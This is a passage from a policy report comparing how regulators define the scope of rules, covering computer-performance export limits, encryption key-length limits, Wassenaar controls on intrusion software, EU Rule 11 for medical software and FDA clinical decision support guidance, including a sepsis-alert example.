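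GAO considered ways to repair the measure. Counting the processors in each computer would save officials from raising the limit with every new chip, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Officials could use a standard test program, but results changed with the operating system, and designers could tune machines to the test. Tying the limit to a published ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers would adjust it automatically. None of these ideas dealt with clusters, because each still rated one machine at a time. The Commerce and Defense Departments broadly accepted GAO's findings but refused its proposal for an expert panel, saying that reviews were already under way. GAO asked for documents describing those reviews but received none.

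McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a 2001 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which argued that no single parameter could measure such systems and that the government should drop the controls on computers altogether. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect common measure was better than none. Their argument has some merit, because a limit can be useful without stopping every adversary. Goodman and colleagues noted that the policy also succeeds when an adversary gets the computing power later, at greater cost and with more uncertainty. That benefit shrinks as computers sold in shops approach the power the military needs.

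### Desktop computers over the limit

By the end of the 1990s, one of the limits covered computers sold in ordinary shops. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched in 1999, exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. President Clinton had already announced that this level would rise to 6,500, but the law delayed part of the change by about six months. Apple used the delay in a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the computer and presented it as a weapon the Pentagon wanted to keep out of the wrong hands. The rule was milder than the advertisement suggested. Below 7,000 MTOPS (12,300 from August 1999), a civilian sale to a Tier 3 country required advance notice, and required a licence only if a government department objected within ten days.

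The G4 is an example of a limit becoming over-inclusive over time. The limit covered a designer's desktop computer because it had stayed the same while chips got faster, and Congress had slowed the process for correcting it. Nobody had decided that such a computer threatened national security. By 2004 most new desktops were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1991 definition of a supercomputer.

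CTP also missed important machines. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in memory, in the speed of their internal connections, and in whether they would survive on a ship or an aircraft. A system for tracking incoming missiles must give its answer within a fixed time and fit into a small space, neither of which CTP measured. CTP captured one feature that made a computer dangerous, while other features were growing in importance.

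The limits ended up following products, as Intel's Itanium server processor illustrates. One chip was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them was rated at about 190,000, less than the 208,000 sum of the individual ratings. The 2002 limit of 190,000 let American companies sell this server to Tier 3 countries without a licence.

In December 2005, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CTP with "adjusted peak performance", and the United States followed in April 2006. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP had failed to distinguish mass-market systems from vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The new formula counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies the peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by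 0.3 for others. The limit became 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reached at 0.83 trillion actual operations per second and a machine built from ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

The weights made the measure reflect some of the regulators' concerns again. They treated vector machines more strictly because these were rarer, easier to trace and better at problems that clusters handled poorly. But the formula still rated each computer separately, so a buyer could continue to link machines that each fell below the limit.

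### Encryption limits measured in bits

Meanwhile, the same government used key length to control encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many.

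Until 1996, the United States treated most encryption products as munitions, and the State Department licensed their export. In 1992 the government agreed to give quick approval to mass-market software with 40-bit keys. Officials had limited computer exports to keep a capability from foreigners, but they limited encryption so that foreigners would use products weak enough for American intelligence agencies to break. The limit therefore had to be low enough for those agencies and high enough for customers to trust the product, and any other attacker with similar computing power would also benefit.

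Companies responded by making weakened versions. Netscape, whose browser was the most popular of the mid-1990s, sold a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. An early export version still used a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, which left 40 for an attacker to guess. Many Americans used the weak version too, because getting the strong one involved more paperwork. The export version of Lotus Notes, an office program, had 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, could recover them. The agency then had to guess only 40 bits, while other attackers had to guess all 64.

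The rule also did not require a licence for printed books, so supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, published its source code as a set of books, carried them to Europe in 1997 and scanned the pages to rebuild the program. This was a pure case of restructuring, because only the medium changed.

Linked computers undermined the limit on key length as they had undermined the MTOPS limit. A key search is easy to divide among many computers, because each can try its own share of the keys independently. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit encryption in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

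By then the government had moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and raised the limit to 56 bits, but only for companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys. At the rate of Doligez's search, finding a 56-bit key would have taken about 1,400 years. The government's own standard for unclassified data, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56-bit keys, and banks relied on it.

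In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, announced that a machine it had built for less than $250,000 had found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after searching roughly a quarter of the possibilities. Volunteers had already broken DES by sharing the search over the internet, but that had taken weeks or months. The machine's price meant that a medium-sized company, and by implication any foreign government, could afford to break encryption at the 56-bit limit.

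In September 1998 the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. In January 2000 it abandoned key length as the main test. The rules now depended mainly on whether a product was an ordinary retail item and who was buying it. Companies could export retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Key length remained a secondary test in some parts of the regulations.

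### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The 1990s limits had also shaped the standards that browsers and websites use to agree on encryption, which let the two sides choose "export-grade" options. These options limited the key that protected the data to 40 bits. They also limited the numbers used in the public-key step, in which the two sides agree on that key, to 512 bits. Public-key methods need much longer numbers than ordinary ciphers because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value.

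After 2000 no law required the weak options, but many servers still offered them to support old software. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered the browser's opening message so that it requested export-grade encryption. The server then sent a weak 512-bit key, and a bug in several browsers made them accept it although they had requested a strong one. Factoring that key into its two primes took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power. Many servers reused the same key for a long time, so factoring it once could expose many connections.

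Logjam, disclosed in May 2015, exploited a weakness in the protocol itself rather than a browser bug. It attacked a different public-key method, Diffie–Hellman, for which many servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of preparation for one prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites with encryption were vulnerable when the researchers began their survey.

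Both attacks worked on modern software whose users had no reason to want export-grade encryption. Repealing a scope rule normally leaves little behind, but this one had changed how products were built, and engineers had to find and remove the weak options server by server. The weakened methods had remained in a shared standard that software makers copied for two decades. The MTOPS limits on computers had no comparable lasting effect, since an owner could replace an underpowered machine.

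## Functional definitions of hacking tools and of European medical software, 2013 to 2026

When export officials set out to control the trade in spyware, they had to describe what the programs do, because no numerical threshold separates spyware from other software. A program that secretly copies messages from a phone needs little computing power and no unusual encryption, so limits on speed or key length would miss it.

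Companies such as Gamma in Britain and Hacking Team in Italy were selling governments software for breaking into suspects' phones and computers, and some customers used it on journalists and political opponents. In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who change their export lists by consensus at a yearly meeting, added such tools to the dual-use list. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), the members had in mind products popularly known as "state trojans" or "lawful malware".

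### What counts as intrusion software

The members called such programs "intrusion software". The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, reproduced their definition in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as confining a program so that it cannot reach the rest of the machine. It must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes a few products by name, including debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking or recovering equipment.

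Spyware on a journalist's phone meets both parts of the definition, because it hides from security software and copies messages. Researchers who find a flaw in a phone often prove it with a short, harmless program that gets past the phone's protections and opens the calculator. That program also meets both parts, because it defeats a countermeasure and makes the phone run outside instructions. The definition applies whether or not the phone's owner agreed or anyone was harmed.

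The members knew that a ban on exporting intrusion software itself would be unworkable. The Wassenaar Arrangement's slides *Changes made to the lists* explain that every copy of such software is different and that any infected computer could become an export violation. A traveller who carried an infected laptop across a border would unknowingly break the law. The control therefore covered the systems, equipment and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. It applied to the console from which a police force directed spyware, but not to the victim's phone.

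The members made one exception to this design by also controlling the "technology", meaning the technical know-how, required to develop intrusion software. That item referred directly to the broad definition, so it covered the know-how behind both the researcher's calculator demonstration and commercial spyware. Many readers missed such distinctions. Access Now, a digital rights group, blamed some of the confusion on the separation between the definition and the list of controlled items.

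### The American draft of May 2015

Each member puts the common list into its own law. The United States already had a narrower control, dating from December 2007, on software for surreptitious listening. Export Law Blog pointed out that this control did not cover software that diverts a program from its normal path, and guessed that officials were struggling with the breadth of the new definition. Officials had first promised a rule for September 2014, but they published a draft on 20 May 2015.

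The draft was stricter than the Wassenaar text required. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and almost the only exception would have been for the US government's own use. The bureau planned to refuse licences, as a rule, for any product that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The draft would also have let the bureau ask applicants for source code.

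The draft explicitly included penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weak points before criminals do. These products have to generate and deliver intrusion software, because a test that never gets past the defences proves little. The draft also treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as controlled technology. American export law generally does not apply to published information, so a researcher could post a working attack online for anyone, including criminals, without a licence, but might need one to describe the same attack privately to the foreign company that could fix it. The bureau later explained that knowledge of a flaw was not in itself controlled, but this was of limited help because a useful report often shows how an attacker would exploit the flaw.

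The draft would also have applied to conversations inside the United States. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, so a security team with a foreign member could have needed a licence to discuss its own work.

The bureau asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research and received more than 250 comments. Comments from civil society included EFF's *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015) and a joint submission from the Open Technology Institute (2015) and other groups. Privacy International, which had campaigned against spyware exports, also thought the draft lacked clear protection for research. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The bureau estimated 58 minutes of paperwork per application, so ten thousand applications would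 take about 9,700 hours, nearly five years of full-time work for one person. The wait for a decision would matter more than the paperwork, since attackers can use a software flaw until the maker fixes it.

### Repairs in 2017 and 2021

The bureau did not put the draft into force. In early 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the Wassenaar text instead. Members agreed on the main changes in December 2017, after failing to do so a year earlier. The 2017 revision exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them, and for "cyber incident response", which means exchanging information needed to deal with an attack. It also narrowed the controlled tools to those that generate, deliver, or exercise "command and control" over intrusion software, and stopped controlling ordinary software updates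 that a system's owner has authorised.

The members left the definition of intrusion software unchanged. The calculator demonstration still met it, but sending the know-how to the phone's maker no longer required a licence. The revision added criteria missing from the 2013 text, such as who receives the information and whether an owner has agreed.

The US rule of 21 October 2021 went further by adding a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows exports to most countries without an application. It excludes a few embargoed countries and, with some exceptions, government customers in countries that raise security concerns. It also restricts exports to private customers in some of those countries, although exporters may still report flaws to them. Unlike the 2013 definition, the exception takes consent into account, and exporters may not use it if they know, or have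 reason to know, that the buyer will attack a system without its owner's permission.

Lawyers disagreed about how useful the exception was. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* (2021) described a permission for many destinations, subject to carve-outs, that added considerable complexity for the security industry. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said it depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. The bureau published answers to common questions within weeks, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*. It then moved the start date from 19 January to 7 March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022). KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information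 security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) noted that the bureau amended ACE again in May 2022 in response to comments.

Under the exception, whether a product is controlled depends on the customer, so the exporter has to check each sale. The 1990s rules that separated civilian from military buyers of computers had the same weakness, as the Arzamas-16 purchase showed. A good scope rule also doesn't guarantee a good licensing decision. The 2013 control clearly covered Hacking Team's products, but Italy gave the company a general export licence in 2015 and withdrew it a year later.

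### Catch and release

The 2015 draft borrowed the phrase "specially designed", which American officials had only recently defined. Export lists control many parts and programs "specially designed" for a listed product, but for decades the main commercial regulations had no general definition of the phrase. It could be read to cover every screw shaped for a fighter aircraft, or only parts with no other use.

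The Commerce Department's definition, in force since October 2013, has two steps, which exporters call "catch and release". The first step catches an item if its development gave it the properties responsible for the performance or function that the list describes. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed product. These two categories are broad enough to include screws.

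The second step releases parts, accessories and software that fit one of several descriptions. It releases fasteners, washers, springs and wire whatever their shape. It also releases a part that matches one already in production for an uncontrolled product in function and performance and has an equivalent form. A third kind of release depends on what the developer intended. It covers, for example, a battery developed for both a fighter and an ordinary airliner, or a general-purpose component developed with no particular product in mind. To use this kind of release, the company needs documents from the time of development.

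That last condition makes the test harder to manipulate than a medical device's label, because a parts maker cannot write its design records after an official has asked for them, whereas a device maker can rewrite its claims when it learns which class they lead to. It also burdens honest firms with record-keeping, and a small firm that kept no records may lose a release it deserves.

Like "specially designed", intrusion software had a broad definition and a list of exclusions. The 2013 exclusions named a handful of product types, so a legitimate tool that nobody had thought of stayed within the definition. The "specially designed" releases mostly state a criterion, such as equivalence to a part already in uncontrolled use, which an exporter can apply to a product that did not exist when officials wrote the rule. The 2017 exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks also state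 criteria. Borrowing the phrase "specially designed" had not protected penetration testers in 2015, because its releases suit parts with both controlled and uncontrolled uses, and a testing tool's whole function was the controlled one.

### Europe's Rule 11 for medical software

European lawmakers were rewriting their medical-device law in the same years. Under the old directive, makers of most stand-alone software could place it in class I, the lowest class, and certify it themselves. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2017 and applied from May 2021, contains a rule written for software, known as Rule 11. It sorts products in this way:

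- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
- It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variations could mean immediate danger.
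- All other software is in class I.

The maker of software above class I needs a certificate from a notified body, a private testing organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. The first line of the list covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Most medical software is meant to do this, so that one category puts nearly the whole field above class I. Regulators' guidance gives one example of software that stays in class I, an app that calculates a woman's fertile days to help her conceive. An app that makes the same calculation to help her avoid pregnancy is in class IIb under a separate rule for contraceptives.

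In December 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU had already rejected another argument for excluding software from the definition of a medical device. Snitem, the French association of medical technology companies, and Philips had challenged a French decree requiring a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe medicines. Philips argued that its hospital program was already a medical device with the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU, so France could not require a further certificate. The French government replied that software which does nothing in or on the human body is not a device.

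The court sided with Philips. It held that a program that uses a particular patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses is a medical device, even if it doesn't act directly on anyone, because the test is the purpose its maker gives it. The judges applied this test to each function separately, so a module that only stores records does not become a device by being sold with one that checks doses. The case came under the old directive, but the reasoning carried over to the new regulation. Makers sometimes want to be covered by such rules. Philips benefited in 2017 because one European mark replaced a national certificate, though coverage became much more expensive under Rule 11.

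According to the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), audits by notified bodies cost a small manufacturer about €13,750 a year, and a notified body charges €52,500 on average to review a change to a product's technical file. Software makers change their products often, and about nine in ten European device makers are small or medium-sized. The EANM (2026), Europe's nuclear medicine association, supports strict regulation but considers certification too complex, slow and costly, particularly for software and for devices that hospitals build themselves.

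It is hard to establish how many programs moved to a higher risk class. Lawyers describe the shift only in general terms. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* finds virtually no medical software left in class I, and Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes the same effect on most medical software, including most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions. The Commission put figures on many of its planned reforms but wrote that the savings from reclassifying devices "cannot be reliably quantified". Without a count of the products that moved, or of the harm they had caused in class I, nobody can say how much of the reclassification was over-inclusion rather than overdue scrutiny.

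The new rule does not yet fully apply to many of the affected programs. The EU postponed the deadlines several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, and software that moved up from class I can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if, among other conditions, its maker doesn't significantly change its design or purpose. This condition suits software poorly, because a company can put off certification by not making significant improvements to its product.

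### The proposal of December 2025

Regulators first tried to soften Rule 11 by interpretation. Guidance from 2019 matched the rule's classes to the IMDRF risk matrix, but all nine boxes were class IIa or higher, even the one for software that only informs care for a non-serious condition. Regulators added explanations and examples to the guidance in June 2025, but guidance cannot change the text of a regulation. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (April 2026) still called the interpretation of the rule "rife with ambiguities". COCIR is the trade association for medical imaging and health software, so its members would gain from a looser rule.

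On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the regulation itself. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aims were to match software's class to clinical risk and avoid needless moves into higher classes. The proposed Rule 11 puts medical software in class I by default, with exceptions that use the matrix's terms for critical, serious and non-serious conditions. The table compares the 2019 guidance with the proposal.

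| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III in both | IIb in both | IIa in both |
| Serious | IIb in both | IIa in both | IIa in both |
| Non-serious | IIa in both | IIa now, I or IIa under the proposal | IIa now, I or IIa under the proposal |

At most two boxes out of nine would change, and COCIR doubts even those. One exception puts software for a disease "in a non-serious situation" in class IIa without mentioning what the output is for. Read literally, it covers an app that lists exercises for a mildly sore elbow. Where two provisions apply to the same device, European law uses the stricter one, so class I would again contain almost no software. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* likewise concludes that the amendment largely confirms that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa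 or above. The drafters probably intended to move the two boxes into class I, since otherwise the opening words about class I would have almost no effect, but the text doesn't settle it.

COCIR also objects that the proposal would give more weight to whether the maker describes its software as "informing" or "driving" care. Under the present rule, software described either way usually needs review by a notified body, so the wording rarely matters for the lowest-risk software. If the amended rule did open class I to such software, the wording could decide whether anyone outside the company checks it.

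COCIR would replace the verbs with a test of professional oversight. Software for a critical condition would be in class III if patients or staff act on its output without a qualified professional's review, and in class IIa if a professional reviews it. Software for non-serious conditions would be in class I either way. This test is more concrete than "inform" and "drive" because an inspector can ask whether a doctor sees the output before anyone acts on it and whether the doctor can reject it.

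The idea is close to FDA's 1989 exemption for "competent human intervention" and has the same problem, because clinicians may not understand a program well enough to catch its errors. COCIR says that oversight must be clinically meaningful and not merely formal, but its proposed text depends on whether the maker *intends* the output for use with oversight. A company could write that into its instructions as easily as it could write "informs", and that one sentence could lower its software two classes, from III to IIa.

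The proposal also affects AI law, because a device's class helps to determine whether the EU AI Act treats it as a high-risk use. Testing organisations oppose much of the loosening. In *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned of fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. It suggested lighter and cheaper testing for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone. That would add an entity-based element to a product-based system. Inspection companies are paid for these checks, so they have as clear an interest in the outcome as COCIR's members.

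As of December 2026 the amendment was not law. The European Parliament's health committee had adopted a position that kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December. The member states' governments adopted their own position on 8 December, and they and Parliament still had to agree on a single text.

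### Why the repairs took so long

| Rule | Adopted or published | Repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar control on intrusion software | December 2013 | Exemptions agreed in December 2017 | 4 years |
| US draft rule | May 2015 | Replacement in force in March 2022 | Nearly 7 years |
| EU Rule 11 | April 2017 | Proposed in December 2025, not yet law | More than 9½ years so far |

The EU's Rule 11 has been the slowest to repair, partly because it has the most demanding procedure. Changes to the Wassenaar rule need the agreement of 41 governments, including Russia's, yet that repair took less than half the time the EU has taken. Critics of the Wassenaar rule could point to a specific activity, reporting flaws, that nearly every government wanted to protect, and a short exemption solved most of the problem. By contrast, Rule 11 works as written, so loosening it means deciding which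 medical software can do without an independent check. The evidence doesn't settle that question, and the interested parties disagree about it.

The American mistake stayed in a draft, so it never applied to researchers in the United States, but the country went more than eight years without the control on spyware tools that it had agreed to in 2013. European companies, by contrast, had to prepare for Rule 11 as adopted, and a firm that has already paid for a class IIa certificate will not get its money back if the class changes.

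Numerical limits are easier to repair than the definitions in these cases. Each increase in the US computer limit mostly meant replacing one number with another. Functional definitions need no such updating, and the 2013 definition of intrusion software is still in use. But an error in a functional definition concerns its meaning, so correcting it reopens the argument over the rule's purpose.

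## When clinical decision software counts as a medical device in the United States, 2016 to 2026

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, took some software out of medical-device law in the United States while the EU was moving most medical software into higher risk classes. Billing programs and electronic patient records were easy cases, but clinical decision support software, which helps professionals decide how to care for a particular patient, was much harder.

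### The four criteria

Decision software falls outside the definition only if it meets four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reproduces them and numbers them in this order:

- **Signals:** the maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a "pattern or signal" from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
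- **Information:** the maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- **Recommendations:** the maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- **Review:** the maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

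Medical software that fails any one of these criteria remains a device. Software for patients always fails, because the recommendations must go to a professional. The review criterion gives legal force to the idea behind FDA's old exemption for "competent human intervention". The health secretary can bring a software function back under the device definition by formal order, after public comment, if the secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

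Congress did not say how many measurements make a "pattern", whether a single answer counts as "recommendations", or how much a clinician must understand to "review" a program. FDA has answered these questions in four documents since 2017, changing its answers each time.

### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

FDA's *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017) interpreted the review criterion strictly, requiring that clinicians be able to reach the same recommendation on their own using publicly available sources. A program that checks a prescription against the drug's official labelling would pass, since a doctor can read the labelling. A program that uses an undisclosed algorithm to choose a blood-pressure drug would fail. So would most machine-learning models, because no doctor can reproduce the predictions of a model trained on thousands of private hospital records.

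FDA's second draft of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) dropped both conditions and instead required developers to describe the program's logic, and the data behind it, in plain language. One of its examples was a machine-learning algorithm that identifies hospital patients with type 1 diabetes who have a higher risk of heart problems after surgery. The algorithm was not a device if the developer explained its logic and inputs, but without that explanation it was a device that FDA would regulate.

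The 2019 draft also adopted the international risk matrix described earlier. Only software that "informs" care could meet the recommendations criterion, and software that "drives" care, treats or diagnoses remained a device. If software informed care but clinicians could not review the basis for its recommendations, FDA would regulate it for serious and critical conditions and use enforcement discretion for non-serious ones. FDA would also use enforcement discretion for patient software if it dealt with a non-serious condition and patients could understand its reasoning.

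The matrix's distinction between driving and informing care again proved hard to apply. Under the international definitions, helping to predict the risk of a disease counts as driving care. FDA quoted that definition in the draft but classed the algorithm for diabetic patients, which predicts a risk, as informing care.

### The 2022 guidance

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the first final version, dropped the verbs and the lenient policies of the drafts. FDA now read the recommendations criterion as requiring software to offer options. A list of possible treatments, even a ranked one, met the criterion, but a single specific diagnosis or treatment did not. FDA also counted risk scores and any statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease as specific outputs. Software for time-critical decisions failed the criterion too.

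The reason was automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. FDA thought clinicians were more likely to be uncritical when given a single answer than when choosing from a list, and that they had less chance to consider other evidence in an emergency.

Between 2019 and 2022, FDA narrowed its reading of which software falls outside the device definition, as its example of opioid addiction software shows. Both versions of its guidance listed software that uses patients' records, family history and prescriptions to flag those who may be addicted. The 2019 version classified it as a device because its maker had not explained the inputs, while the 2022 version did so because the software gave a specific output, which no explanation could remedy.

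Lawyers objected that the statute mentions neither lists nor urgency. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) called FDA's reading narrower than Congress intended, and Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) noted that various products exempt under the 2019 draft no longer qualified for exemption. The law firm Covington later pointed out that developers seemed to need a list even where only one treatment was appropriate. A maker could avoid regulation by adding worse options to the screen, which would make the product less useful.

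### What changed in January 2026

FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Regulated device | Still a device, but FDA does not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
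| Risk scores | Regulated devices | FDA does not enforce the rules for some, such as a long-term heart risk |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendations and review criteria | Fail the review criterion |
| Repeated measurements | A pattern, so the software fails the signals criterion | The same, except that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not make a pattern |
| Information about the patient | What clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information, if well-accepted sources support its relevance |
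| Explaining the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods, its data and its test results | A summary of the general approach, its data and its test results, in detail suited to the user |

FDA's most important change is in how it enforces the rules on software that gives a single recommendation. It still interprets the statute's exemption as excluding software that gives a specific output, so the products it now leaves alone are legally devices. DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) warns that FDA can withdraw this leniency for one product or a whole category. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that software with a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. FDA's text mostly contradicts this. The one kind of single answer that FDA did move outside the device definition is telling a doctor that a cancer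 patient belongs to the group for which FDA has approved a particular drug.

FDA moved its treatment of urgency within the guidance but changed almost nothing else about it. It took time-critical decisions out of its discussion of recommendations, missed one reference, and reissued the document on 29 January to delete it. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirmed that urgency still counts under the review criterion. Urgency also rules out the new leniency, which covers only software that fails the criteria solely because it gives a single recommendation. FDA will not enforce device requirements for a program that predicts a patient's future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program if the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

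### One sepsis tool in seven versions

The hypothetical small software firm from earlier in this report sells hospitals a sepsis alert. Doctors must treat sepsis quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality. FDA has not ruled on any of the following versions of the alert, but its 2026 examples suggest these results.

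| Version | What it does | Criteria it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside alarm | Reads heart rate and blood oxygen every hour and alerts a nurse to possible sepsis | All four | Regulated device |
| Records alarm | Gives the same alert from diagnoses and laboratory results | Recommendations, review | Regulated device |
| Morning list | Gives no alert, but lists possible causes of the patient's symptoms, including sepsis, with sources | Possibly review | Unclear |
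| Planning list | Before a planned operation, lists precautions against infection that suit the patient, with sources | None | Not a device |
| Planning score | Gives the patient's risk of sepsis in the 90 days after the operation as one figure, with sources | Recommendations | Device, but FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Planning list with genetics | Also analyses the patient's DNA sequence | Signals, information | Regulated device |
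| Unexplained planning list | Gives the same precautions as the planning list, but not the data or main factors behind them | Review | Regulated device |

A sepsis alarm that uses only ordinary medical information from patient records is still a medical device if it tells a nurse that a patient has a life-threatening condition and needs attention now. FDA includes alarms of this kind on its list of regulated devices. If the maker removes the urgency, the software no longer counts as a device, but it becomes one again if the maker adds genetic data or withholds the explanation for its output.

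The morning list is hard to classify because FDA has not said when a decision becomes time-critical, an omission Covington also criticises. A doctor on a morning round has time to read the sources, but one who sees sepsis on the list and thinks the diagnosis likely should act within the hour.

The planning score's legal status has changed twice. Under the 2019 draft it would probably have been outside the device definition, like the explained algorithm for diabetic patients. Under the 2022 guidance it was a regulated device, and since January 2026 it has been a device for which FDA does not enforce the requirements. The maker could also turn the score into a planning list by hiding the figure and using the same calculation to rank the precautions, which would improve the product's legal position but give the doctor less information.

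### What the Epic sepsis model did in practice

Epic, whose electronic records system many American hospitals use, built a sepsis model into that system. Hospitals adopted the model widely without FDA review. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong and colleagues, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

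The researchers also measured how well the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan test found 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests.

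Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Most alerts were still false, and the large number of alerts burdened staff.

These results expose a weakness in the review criterion, which depends on whether a clinician can see the basis for a recommendation, not on whether the recommendation is good. Epic's first version was a regression model, a formula that adds up patient characteristics with fixed weights. Epic could have printed the formula on a page, and the model would still have missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan. The second version, which combines many decision trees trained on each hospital's own data, is harder to explain but appears more accurate, although the studies are not directly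 comparable.

FDA partly covers this gap by recommending that software makers describe their test results to users. But if the software is outside the device definition, FDA does not check those results before doctors rely on them.

### Views of the 2026 revision

Commentators who advise software makers disagreed about how much had changed. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* described a significant shift, partly because FDA had also withdrawn its guidance on clinical evidence for medical software on 7 January. The version of 29 January still lists that guidance among FDA's existing policies. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) said FDA had tightened its explanation of scope and risk, and Covington found no fundamental deregulation. The change greatly benefited makers of long-term risk scores but did almost nothing for makers of alarms or image-reading software.

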